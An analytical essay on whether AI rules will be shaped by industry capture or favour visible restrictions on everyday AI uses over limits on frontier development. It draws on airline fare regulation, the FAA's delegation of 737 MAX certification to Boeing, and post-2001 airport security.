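# Regulatory capture and visible AI rules that burden everyday uses without slowing frontier development

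## The two predictions and what would count as evidence for them

US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 artificial intelligence (AI) bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as varied as faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control.

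Two worries about this lawmaking come up often, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) raises both as questions in *The Crux List*, a post that collects points on which a change of mind could shift someone's estimate of the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. On national regulation, Mowshowitz asks, "How much regulatory capture should we expect?" and then how far governments will choose measures that "destroy mundane utility to look like they're doing something" while AI capabilities keep advancing at the same speed. Mundane utility is the benefit people get from AI in ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter or making sense of a lab result. Mowshowitz doesn't answer either question. The corresponding predictions are that AI companies will come to steer the rules that bind them, and that governments will focus on restrictions that burden ordinary users but not the most advanced developers.

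Either claim can be true without the other. If companies persuade a legislature to drop a useful safety bill, that is capture, but users keep every tool they had. If a school board bans chatbots because parents are angry, pupils lose access to them even if no company was involved. The claims are also slightly in tension, because AI companies earn money from everyday use and would normally use their influence to protect it, unless a restriction hurt their rivals more than it hurt them.

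The two predictions can also come true together. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, but warn that it is evidence only of what one interested observer expected the commission to do, not of what the commission did.

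### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that no company pushed for is an ordinary policy failure. Failed lobbying isn't capture either, nor is lobbying that leads to a good rule, which does happen because companies know things about their technology that regulators don't.

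The first part is hard to apply because someone has to say what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) makes this point about capture claims in general, and the problem is worse for AI, where the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter and Moss don't pick a theory of the public interest, but they ask anyone who alleges capture to state one clearly enough that a critic could show it to be wrong. For an AI rule, a usable version might be that the rule should reduce the harm its sponsors named by more than the burden it puts on people who use AI. Many people would dispute that standard, but it is clear enough for them to argue against.

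The second part requires comparing the rule with what it would have looked like if the industry had stayed silent. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that companies had a motive or benefited from a rule isn't enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common. Yackee's *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, offers some support for this view. It found that interest groups tended to call a rulemaking captured when they hadn't got their way, so an accusation of capture is weak evidence, whoever makes it.

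Capture can push a rule in either direction. In protective capture, the industry's influence makes rules stricter for newcomers and so shields established firms, as when a large company persuades a government to require a licence that a start-up can't afford. The economist George Stigler's theory of regulation, from 1971, was mostly about this. In weakening capture, influence makes the rules or their enforcement laxer. Carpenter and Moss, who call this "corrosive" capture, count it as the likelier problem of recent decades. One of their examples is a set of rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal bank regulators freed national banks from state mortgage laws. (A national rule that overrides state rules in this way is known as preemption.)

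If a strict AI rule counts as evidence that big companies wanted to shut out rivals, and a lax one counts as evidence that they wanted to be left alone, then no rule could count against the claim of regulatory capture. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to specify in advance which kind they mean, and then find evidence that the companies asked for it.

Even a close match between what firms want and what they get can be misleading evidence of capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the US workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He concluded that the cost of compliance now kept out new competitors, which suited the large firms. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that a rule may also stay in place because the public supports it, or through inertia, since changes can be blocked at many points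 in American lawmaking. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so a rule that an industry has influenced may still leave the public better off than no rule.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

A use rule governs a particular application of AI, such as hiring, schooling or medical advice. Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy chatbots is an example. A model rule governs the developer or the model itself, whatever anyone later uses it for. An example is California's SB 53, also from 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue developers of the most advanced models for up to $1 million if they fail to report safety incidents or break their own published safety frameworks.

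Lawmakers often decide which models a model rule covers by setting a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies. Compute is a stand-in for capability and risk, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other options, including the model's development cost, its scores on tests of dangerous skills, and its number of commercial users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would rather cover the large developer as a company than any single model. Their approach still belongs with the model rules because it doesn't depend on how the AI is used.

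Some rules are hard to classify as rules on use or on development. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony for developers to train a chatbot to comfort its users emotionally. The bill puts the duty on the developer but targets one use. A developer could obey it and keep training more capable models for other work, so in its effect on the pace of development it is closer to a use rule. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary between a model and the product around it also causes practical problems: duties on the wrong party, duplicated compliance work and gaps in enforcement.

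### What it would take to slow the frontier

Frontier development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Building such a system takes advanced chips, electricity, skilled researchers and a lot of money. A rule can slow the work only if it limits one of these inputs or makes the developer wait.

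*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. Such limits may not hold if developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with modest computing power, because a rule on large computing clusters would not cover that work. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to learn how to do this.

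A required delay before training slows frontier development directly. During a delay before release, the public can't use the finished model, but the company can, and it can start on the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If those holds don't extend to training, they burden users immediately but slow development only to the extent that lost sales reduce its funding.

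Rules on use can have the same indirect effect, because everyday customers help pay for frontier training. The effect would have to be large to matter, and an argument that relies on it should include evidence of lost revenue.

### Other explanations for the same rule

A symbolic regulation is a rule that mainly shows that the government has acted and does little to reduce the stated harm. The idea goes back at least to Edelman's *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), which examines when the public stays quiet while government makes policy on business. *Symbolic Environmental Politics* distinguishes symbolic from authentic politics by aim as well as result. It says authentic politics tries to solve a problem, while symbolic politics tries to calm public unrest. Observers can often measure the result, but the aim is harder to establish, and Mowshowitz's phrase "to look like they're doing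 something" is a claim about aim.

There is a reason to suspect that aim in AI policy. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that one high-profile "AI bill" can bring a politician more electoral reward than several narrow ones, even when the narrow ones would be more precise. (So far, airport security is a better example than AI for understanding why voters reward visible measures.) But a rule that burdens users without slowing frontier development may have a more innocent origin, and a case has to rule out at least these three explanations.

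Lawmakers may not have known better. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments can still change a technology's course early in its development but can't foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, change has become difficult. Legal institutions also tend to move more slowly than the technology. To tell ignorance from display, one can look at what advice lawmakers had when they voted and whether they changed the rule once its faults came out.

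The public may also want the government to deal with present harms first. Nearly every US state has banned sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent to them. Parents have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. A legislator who starts with these harms may be responding to people who have already been hurt, whatever the risks from future systems.

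Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could chill parody and satire, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The same amendment may limit what a government can force developers to disclose. It is unclear how far this protects frontier development. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a system of government approval for training or release could contain enough procedural safeguards to be constitutional even if the First Amendment covers language models. If that's right, the claim that courts would block model rules is a weaker excuse for their absence than it sounds.

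A use rule that doesn't slow frontier development has failed only if it was meant to. Nobody expected a ban on therapy chatbots in Illinois to delay the next large training run. Use rules and model rules also don't have to compete. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, recommends frontier rules as a complement to rules on use cases. Many use rules with no effect on frontier development are therefore weak evidence for the prediction about visible measures. The evidence would be much stronger if a government restricted everyday use in response to fears about advanced AI, or if it restricted everyday use and then rejected a model rule on the grounds that it had already acted.

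### Four questions, tried on an invented rule

The same four questions apply to an aircraft regulator, a privacy law or an AI bill:

- Who shaped the rule? The best evidence is a change between drafts, together with a record of who asked for it.
- What did it cost ordinary users, in money, time or things they can no longer do?
- Did the dangerous activity slow down, compared with what would have happened otherwise?
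- Who gained? The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. A winner is a reason to go back and look harder at who shaped the rule.

Suppose a country passes a law on medical chatbots after two deaths from wrong drug doses. Every company whose chatbot answers medical questions must pass a $500,000 yearly audit, and chatbots may give dosing information only to registered clinicians. The first draft exempted companies with less than $10 million in revenue. The two largest developers wrote to the committee calling the exemption unsafe, and the committee dropped it.

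That looks like protective capture, and the companies plainly had a motive. But if the national medical association had made the same request a month earlier, the committee might have dropped the exemption anyway, and we couldn't tell whether capture was the cause. If the doctors had said nothing, the evidence for capture would be much stronger, though someone would still have to show that the exemption would have been better for the public.

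The rules burden users. A parent who asks at midnight how much fever medicine to give a child gets a refusal, and may phone a pharmacist or guess. The audit costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one, so it takes 25% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year and 0.005% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Some small companies will close, and their customers will move to the large developers and lose whatever the smaller companies' products did better. The requirement also creates a market for auditors.

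Frontier development goes on as before, because the medical chatbot law doesn't affect chips, electricity, researchers or investment, and no developer has to wait before training anything. If dosing accidents fall, though, the law has done what parliament wanted. If they don't fall, and parliament's own advisers had predicted this before the vote, it is fair to call the law symbolic. If ministers shelve a bill on large training runs the next year because the country "already has an AI law", the medical chatbot law also becomes evidence for the prediction about visible measures.

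## Airline fares and aircraft safety: two US regulators and the firms they oversaw

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave American airlines two kinds of regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) came to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also grew out of the act, decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. Critics have accused both of serving the companies they oversaw, the CAB by keeping competitors out (protective capture) and the FAA by being too lenient with the aircraft maker Boeing (weakening capture).

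### Why a small industry can beat its customers

The standard explanation of protective capture comes from Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His argument requires only that people pay attention to politics in proportion to what they have at stake, not that officials are corrupt.

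Suppose five airlines of equal size carry 20 million passengers a year, and a rule against new competitors lets them add $3 to every fare. Passengers lose $60 million and each airline gains $12 million. Someone who flies twice a year loses $6, which wouldn't repay an hour spent reading about aviation policy. An airline could spend $1 million on lobbyists and campaign contributions and still come out $11 million ahead. (In reality some people would stop flying at the higher price, so passengers would lose more than the airlines gained. The rule could pass anyway.)

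Elections don't easily correct this, because voters elect representatives and don't vote directly on air fares. Stigler argued that a politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the people who benefit from each refusal barely notice.

Stigler also explained why an industry would ask for protection from newcomers instead of cash. A subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

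Some of Stigler's evidence was striking. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and states tended to set tighter weight limits on trucks where railroad hauls were short. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It's hard to see how this difference protected the roads. His other test, of when states began to license 11 occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, with more than half of the estimates not statistically significant.

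Stigler's account also did not easily explain regulations that cost the industry money. Before the government created Amtrak, for example, regulators made railroads keep running passenger trains that the companies wanted to drop. Sam Peltzman offered an explanation in 1976, which Baily (1989) sets out in *Summary of the Papers*. Peltzman argued that politicians seek votes wherever they are easiest to win, so they take some of the industry's profit and spend it on groups of consumers. In the example above, a committee chair might hold the surcharge to $2 and make the airlines serve a few small towns, but the airlines would still be better off than under open competition. This is more realistic than Stigler's version but harder to test, since many splits of the benefits would fit it.

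Peltzman has since taken a less absolute view than Stigler. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that even rules that improve safety on balance can favor large firms. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works is expensive, and a big company can afford it more easily than a small one.

### What the firm knows and the government doesn't

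Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole looked at another source of influence, the firm's private information. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that they published in final form in 1991, model a firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm produces *q* units at a total cost of

*C* = (*β* − *e*)*q*,

where *β* measures how costly its technology is and *e* is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. The firm knows *β*. Congress sees only the output and the total cost, so it can't tell an efficient firm that is coasting from an inefficient one that is working hard. The agency investigates and, with some probability, discovers the true *β*. It can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that it learned nothing.

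An efficient firm gains from that silence. Suppose it can do a job for $80 million that would cost an inefficient firm $100 million. If Congress needs the job done and doesn't know which kind of firm it has, it pays $100 million, and the efficient firm keeps the extra $20 million. The firm would spend up to that amount to keep the agency quiet. But bribes are illegal, and the usual substitutes are wasteful. One is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry, which gives officials a reason to please a future employer. If the firm has to spend $4 to give officials something they value at $1, the most it can offer them is worth $5 million to them.

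Congress can pay the agency at least $5 million to report what it knows, or it can change the contract so that the secret is worth less than $20 million. In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress does some of both. It moves toward contracts that simply repay the firm's costs, which leave the firm less profit to hide but also less reason to be efficient.

This kind of influence goes to groups that benefit from keeping information from Congress, because withholding it is the favor the agency can offer. Groups that want Congress to be well informed have no comparable leverage. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself wants what is best for society, which they call "clearly an oversimplification".

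### Forty years without a new national airline

The CAB's record on entry is close to what Stigler predicted. Sixteen national airlines, known as trunk carriers, received the right in 1938 to keep flying their existing routes. The Board never admitted another, though 79 airlines applied for trunk certificates from 1950 on, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. Passenger traffic grew by 14% to 16% a year between 1938 and 1977, according to *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013), so a lack of demand can't explain the refusals. Over the same period, mergers reduced the 16 trunk carriers to 11.

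The Board did license smaller airlines, but it mostly confined them to routes that fed passengers to the trunk carriers. In 1978 they still had less than 10% of domestic traffic. A trunk carrier that wanted to enter a route had to show that it wouldn't harm the airline already there. By 1958 one airline had an effective monopoly on 23 of the 100 busiest city pairs, and two airlines shared nearly all the traffic on another 57.

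The industry had asked for this system. A 1934 law had focused on maximum fares and excess profits, but the 1938 act also let the regulator set minimum fares. Borenstein and Rose describe the result as "protective economic regulation" that the industry had succeeded in establishing. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine 1981) is more charitable to Congress. After years of Depression bankruptcies, legislators had reason to think that open competition would ruin a promising industry, and the bill's Senate manager denied that it would shield existing airlines from future competitors. If Levine is right, the airlines got their protection by persuading Congress that it was good for everyone.

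Passengers paid much higher fares as a result. The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare the fares it regulated with those of lightly regulated airlines in California. In 1965 Levine found that the cheapest ticket between Boston and Washington cost $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, on similar planes and a route only 59 miles shorter. Theodore Keeler estimated in 1972 that regulated fares were between 20% and nearly 100% above the long-run cost of a competitive airline. His model predicted actual fares on the unregulated routes to within about 3%, which makes his estimate more credible. Economists made similar comparisons in Texas after Southwest Airlines got its certificate there in 1971.

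The airlines didn't become very rich. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights, which left their planes emptier. In the early 1960s airlines on the California routes filled more than 71% of their seats, over 15 percentage points more than the trunk carriers did. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added still more flights, and by the early 1970s they were filling less than half of their seats. Much of what passengers overpaid went toward flying empty seats. Business travelers got frequent flights and a good chance of an empty seat beside them. Airline workers probably earned 10% to 15% more than they otherwise would have.

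### Why the Board's industry couldn't save it

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that publicized the Board's high fares. Presidents then appointed reformers to run it, first John Robson and later the economist Alfred Kahn, who began approving discounts and arguing that the Board should be abolished. In October 1978 President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out control of routes and fares by 1983 and closed the Board by 1985.

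Most large airlines had fought the change, although their opposition split toward the end. Levine calls the outcome "flatly inconsistent with the Stigler hypothesis". He had worked under Kahn at the Board and was not a neutral observer, but he points to a real difficulty, since a rich and well-organized industry lost to millions of occasional passengers who had almost no organization.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to defend the theory. As Baily summarizes the argument, regulation had been worth about 10% of revenue to the airlines and their employees until the late 1960s. Competition over schedules then eroded those gains, and by 1978 the companies had none left to defend. Peltzman found a similar pattern in railroads, stockbroking and banking. Trucking didn't fit, because its unionized workers were earning a premium of over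 30% that was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. He thought the older view, that governments regulate to fix market failures, better explained events in long-distance telephone service.

Roger Noll and Levine disputed the airline evidence at the meeting where Peltzman presented his paper. They argued that the payoff from regulation had been rising, not falling. Peltzman's explanation also leaves open why the airlines fought to keep regulation if it was no longer worth anything to them. Part of the reason may be that nobody knew which airlines would survive open competition.

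McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes another explanation, from the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. They accept that the industry captured its regulators but think politicians ended that control through public hearings, with help from economists and reform-minded appointees. I think their explanation is consistent with Stigler's account of how protection begins.

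It does conflict with his expectation that protection will last as long as the industry wants it. Borenstein and Rose doubt that anyone can separate the causes with so few cases.

The benefit to passengers is also harder to measure than the California fares suggest. After inflation, revenue per passenger-mile fell by 2.0% a year in the decade after 1978, but it had fallen by 2.1% a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose compared fares in 2011 with the formula that the Board had used near its end, which the government still updates. Passengers paid about 26% less than the formula fare, a saving of roughly $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes that planes are 55% full, and in 2011 they were 83% full. Spreading the cost over the extra passengers lowers the formula fare by 27%, which eliminates the saving. That correction is fair only if regulated airlines would have filled their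 planes equally well, and until the mid-1970s their planes had been getting emptier.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Congress didn't deregulate safety. The government's main difficulty in regulating it is the one in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the firm knows more than its regulator. Nobody knows a new aircraft as well as the engineers who designed it. (Governments face a similar difficulty with AI developers that test their own models.) The FAA has long dealt with its own lack of knowledge by letting manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing did this under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. The company chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and they stayed on its payroll and answered to its managers.

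The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The original version worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

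In March 2016 the FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that it worked only at high speed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the version that worked across a wider range of speeds. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

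On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated soon afterward that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. In both crashes MCAS had acted on a false sensor reading. China grounded the MAX on March 11. The United States followed on March 13, after most other countries.

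In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

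### How much of this was capture?

Boeing's deception isn't by itself evidence of capture. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a captured agency learns something and hides it from Congress. The FAA's training officials never learned about the expanded version of MCAS. Delegation made that more likely because it left the agency with less knowledge.

The House investigators had better evidence of capture in two other disputes, where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. One was over whether debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and the other over lightning protection on the 787. Even so, the managers might have overruled the specialists because they thought the specialists were wrong.

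The most direct example is a law Congress passed in 2018. Boeing and its trade associations lobbied for provisions in it that pushed the FAA to delegate more work and made it harder for the agency to take work back. President Trump signed the law 24 days before the Lion Air crash, and Congress partly reversed those provisions two years later. The law can't have contributed to the crashes, because the FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017.

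The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers. Companies must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and managers who pressure the FAA's representatives face fines. But Boeing still has influence. The act would have required a newer cockpit alert system on any plane certified after 2022, and when two MAX versions missed the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes.

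The FAA has since begun to delegate more to Boeing again. After the crashes, it had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

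The case for delegation is the safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, navigation and pilot training account for much of the improvement, so the record doesn't prove that delegation makes flying safer, but it does make it hard to argue that a regulator that delegates must be captured.

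Ending delegation would also be expensive. The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending his own agency, but the FAA would clearly have to hire many engineers whom Boeing also wants.

Carpenter and Moss set a standard of proof that would rule out much of the case against the FAA, but they also think governments can limit capture without abandoning regulation. In their book, Nolan McCarty argues that agencies depend most on industry when a subject is complex and they lack experts of their own. Daniel Schwarcz examines US insurance regulation, where some states fund advocates to represent consumers before the regulator. Such an advocate could watch the regulator on behalf of Stigler's scattered passengers, but couldn't have found a software change that Boeing was hiding. To learn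 of such changes, the FAA depends on engineers inside the company who are willing to speak up. An expert panel created by the 2020 act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against the employees who represent the FAA, but that retaliation was still possible.

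## Airport security after 2001: why governments favour measures that voters can see

The FAA knew less than Boeing about the 737 MAX, and voters know even less about most of what their government does to keep them safe. An airline passenger can see a guard and an X-ray machine but can't tell whether the police have an informer inside a terrorist cell. A government that wants re-election therefore has a reason to pay for the guard, even if the informer would save more lives.

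### Why voters might get too many guards

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models this problem with voters, a government and a terrorist organization. Voters can observe security measures that each protect against one type of attack, but not those that work against attacks in general. Terrorists switch to whatever type of attack the government has guarded against least. The government cares less about security than voters do, and would like to keep some of the money for itself or its friends.

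Suppose a government has $60 million to spend, and terrorists can attack either a plane or a train. A successful attack would kill 200 people on the plane or 100 on the train. With no spending, either attack has a 60% chance of success. Each $10 million spent on airport checkpoints lowers the chance for planes by 10 percentage points and leaves the chance for trains unchanged. Each $10 million spent on informers lowers both chances by 5 points. The terrorists choose the attack with the higher expected death toll, which is the chance of success multiplied by the deaths if it succeeds.

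| Spending | Expected deaths, plane attack | Expected deaths, train attack | Terrorists' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 60 | Plane (120) |
| $60 million on checkpoints | 0 | 60 | Train (60) |
| $20 million on checkpoints, $40 million on informers | 40 | 40 | Either (40) |

The last row shows the best the government can do with its budget. But voters can't see informers, so a government that says it spent $40 million on them may have given the money to a friend's company. Voters who suspect this can insist on checkpoints instead. That is reasonable, because spending on checkpoints halves the expected deaths compared with no spending, but it leads to 20 more expected deaths than the best plan. Half of the checkpoint money achieves nothing, because after the first $30 million the terrorists prefer to attack trains.

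My numerical example is much simpler than Bueno de Mesquita's model, but his main result is similar. Electoral pressure leads the government to spend more on observable measures than is best for society. He finds that the problem is worse when the government cares more about enriching itself and when terrorists have more types of attack to choose from. Voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less from it on matters other than security.

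### What voters reward after a flood

Some of the best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares the votes a US president's party gains from disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, with the votes it gains from preparedness, such as flood control. It covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. The statistical model controls for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so a county's habit of voting Republican couldn't produce the result.

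Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

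Preparedness was nonetheless a very good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. After adding the benefits in later years and allowing for interest and for flood defenses wearing out, Healy and Malhotra put the value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15. This is an average for the projects the government funded, and an additional project would probably return less.

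It's less clear that visibility explains what voters did. The only relief that won votes was money paid directly to individuals. Voters didn't reward relief such as clearing debris from streets, which is easy to see, or large preparedness projects, which people should notice more than small ones. Voters may simply like receiving checks. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they couldn't test whether better-publicized projects won more votes.

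Healy and Malhotra mention one program that made preparedness more prominent. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave grants to 57 communities and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways. They also name airport security as a likely exception to their finding, because it is preparation that everyone can see.

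The political scientist Murray Edelman, an early writer on symbolic politics, argued that large, unorganized groups often settle for a reassuring sign that the government has acted, while small, organized groups get the material benefits. In a 1986 article on blame avoidance, Kent Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. An official who relaxes a security rule gets little thanks for the shorter lines but much of the blame if an attacker takes advantage.

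### Bags, weapons and shoes

Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). It gave the agency until November 19, 2002, to replace private screeners at passenger checkpoints with federal ones, and until the end of that year to start screening all checked bags. Before the attacks, only about 5% of checked bags were screened.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures...*, compared airports that began screening bags on different dates. New York's JFK began in October 2002 and Atlanta about two months later, so a drop in passengers at JFK but not at Atlanta would suggest that screening was the cause. They also looked at passengers who were only changing planes at an airport, whose bags weren't screened there. If JFK had lost passengers for some other reason, the number of connecting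 passengers should have fallen too.

Bag screening reduced the number of passengers starting a trip by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. It had no detectable effect on connecting passengers. On trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, the drop was about 16%, which suggests that many people drove instead. Most airports made passengers take their bags to a separate screening area. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that checked bags out of sight after passengers handed them over at the ticket counter, so at least some of the burden was avoidable.

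Blalock and colleagues estimate very roughly that bag screening cost airlines $1.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2002, so it is unlikely to be a case of capture by the airlines. Manufacturers of screening machines gained, since the TSA had deployed more than 8,300 by January 2004, but their sales aren't evidence that they shaped the law.

Driving is more dangerous than flying, so the lost passengers also matter for safety. Blalock and colleagues multiplied 3.2 million lost trips by 2.7 boardings per trip, and then by 15 extra road deaths per million lost boardings, a ratio from their related research. This gave about 129 deaths in the fourth quarter of 2002. That is probably too high for that quarter, because the calculation applies the 6% drop to the whole country for all three months, while by the paper's dating, 33 of the 50 busiest airports didn't start screening until January 1, 2003.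 The figure makes more sense as an estimate for one full quarter of nationwide screening, before airports had learned to do it smoothly.

Some estimates are higher. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an essay that attributes 500 or more road deaths a year to the new security procedures. That is close to four times 129, but Blalock and colleagues couldn't measure the effect beyond early 2003 and expected passengers to come back slowly as airports improved their equipment. Their related paper, *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009), estimates 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all, but those figures cover travelers' whole response to the attacks. In the Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005), Blalock gave both fear and "security hassles" as reasons for the switch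 to driving. Bag screening can't explain the deaths in 2001 because it hadn't started.

Passenger checkpoints performed badly in tests. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that government investigators posing as passengers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. The secretary of homeland security reassigned the TSA's acting head (Schneier, 2015, *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*). The department's inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that a new round of tests that September had been "disappointing and troubling" (Kasperowicz, 2015, *Watchdog slams TSA*).

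These results suggest that the effort a government puts into a single measure can be partly visible and partly hidden. Passengers can see that a checkpoint exists and how long it takes to get through, but not how often it misses a weapon. If voters reward only what they can see, a government has little electoral reason to make the checkpoint work well.

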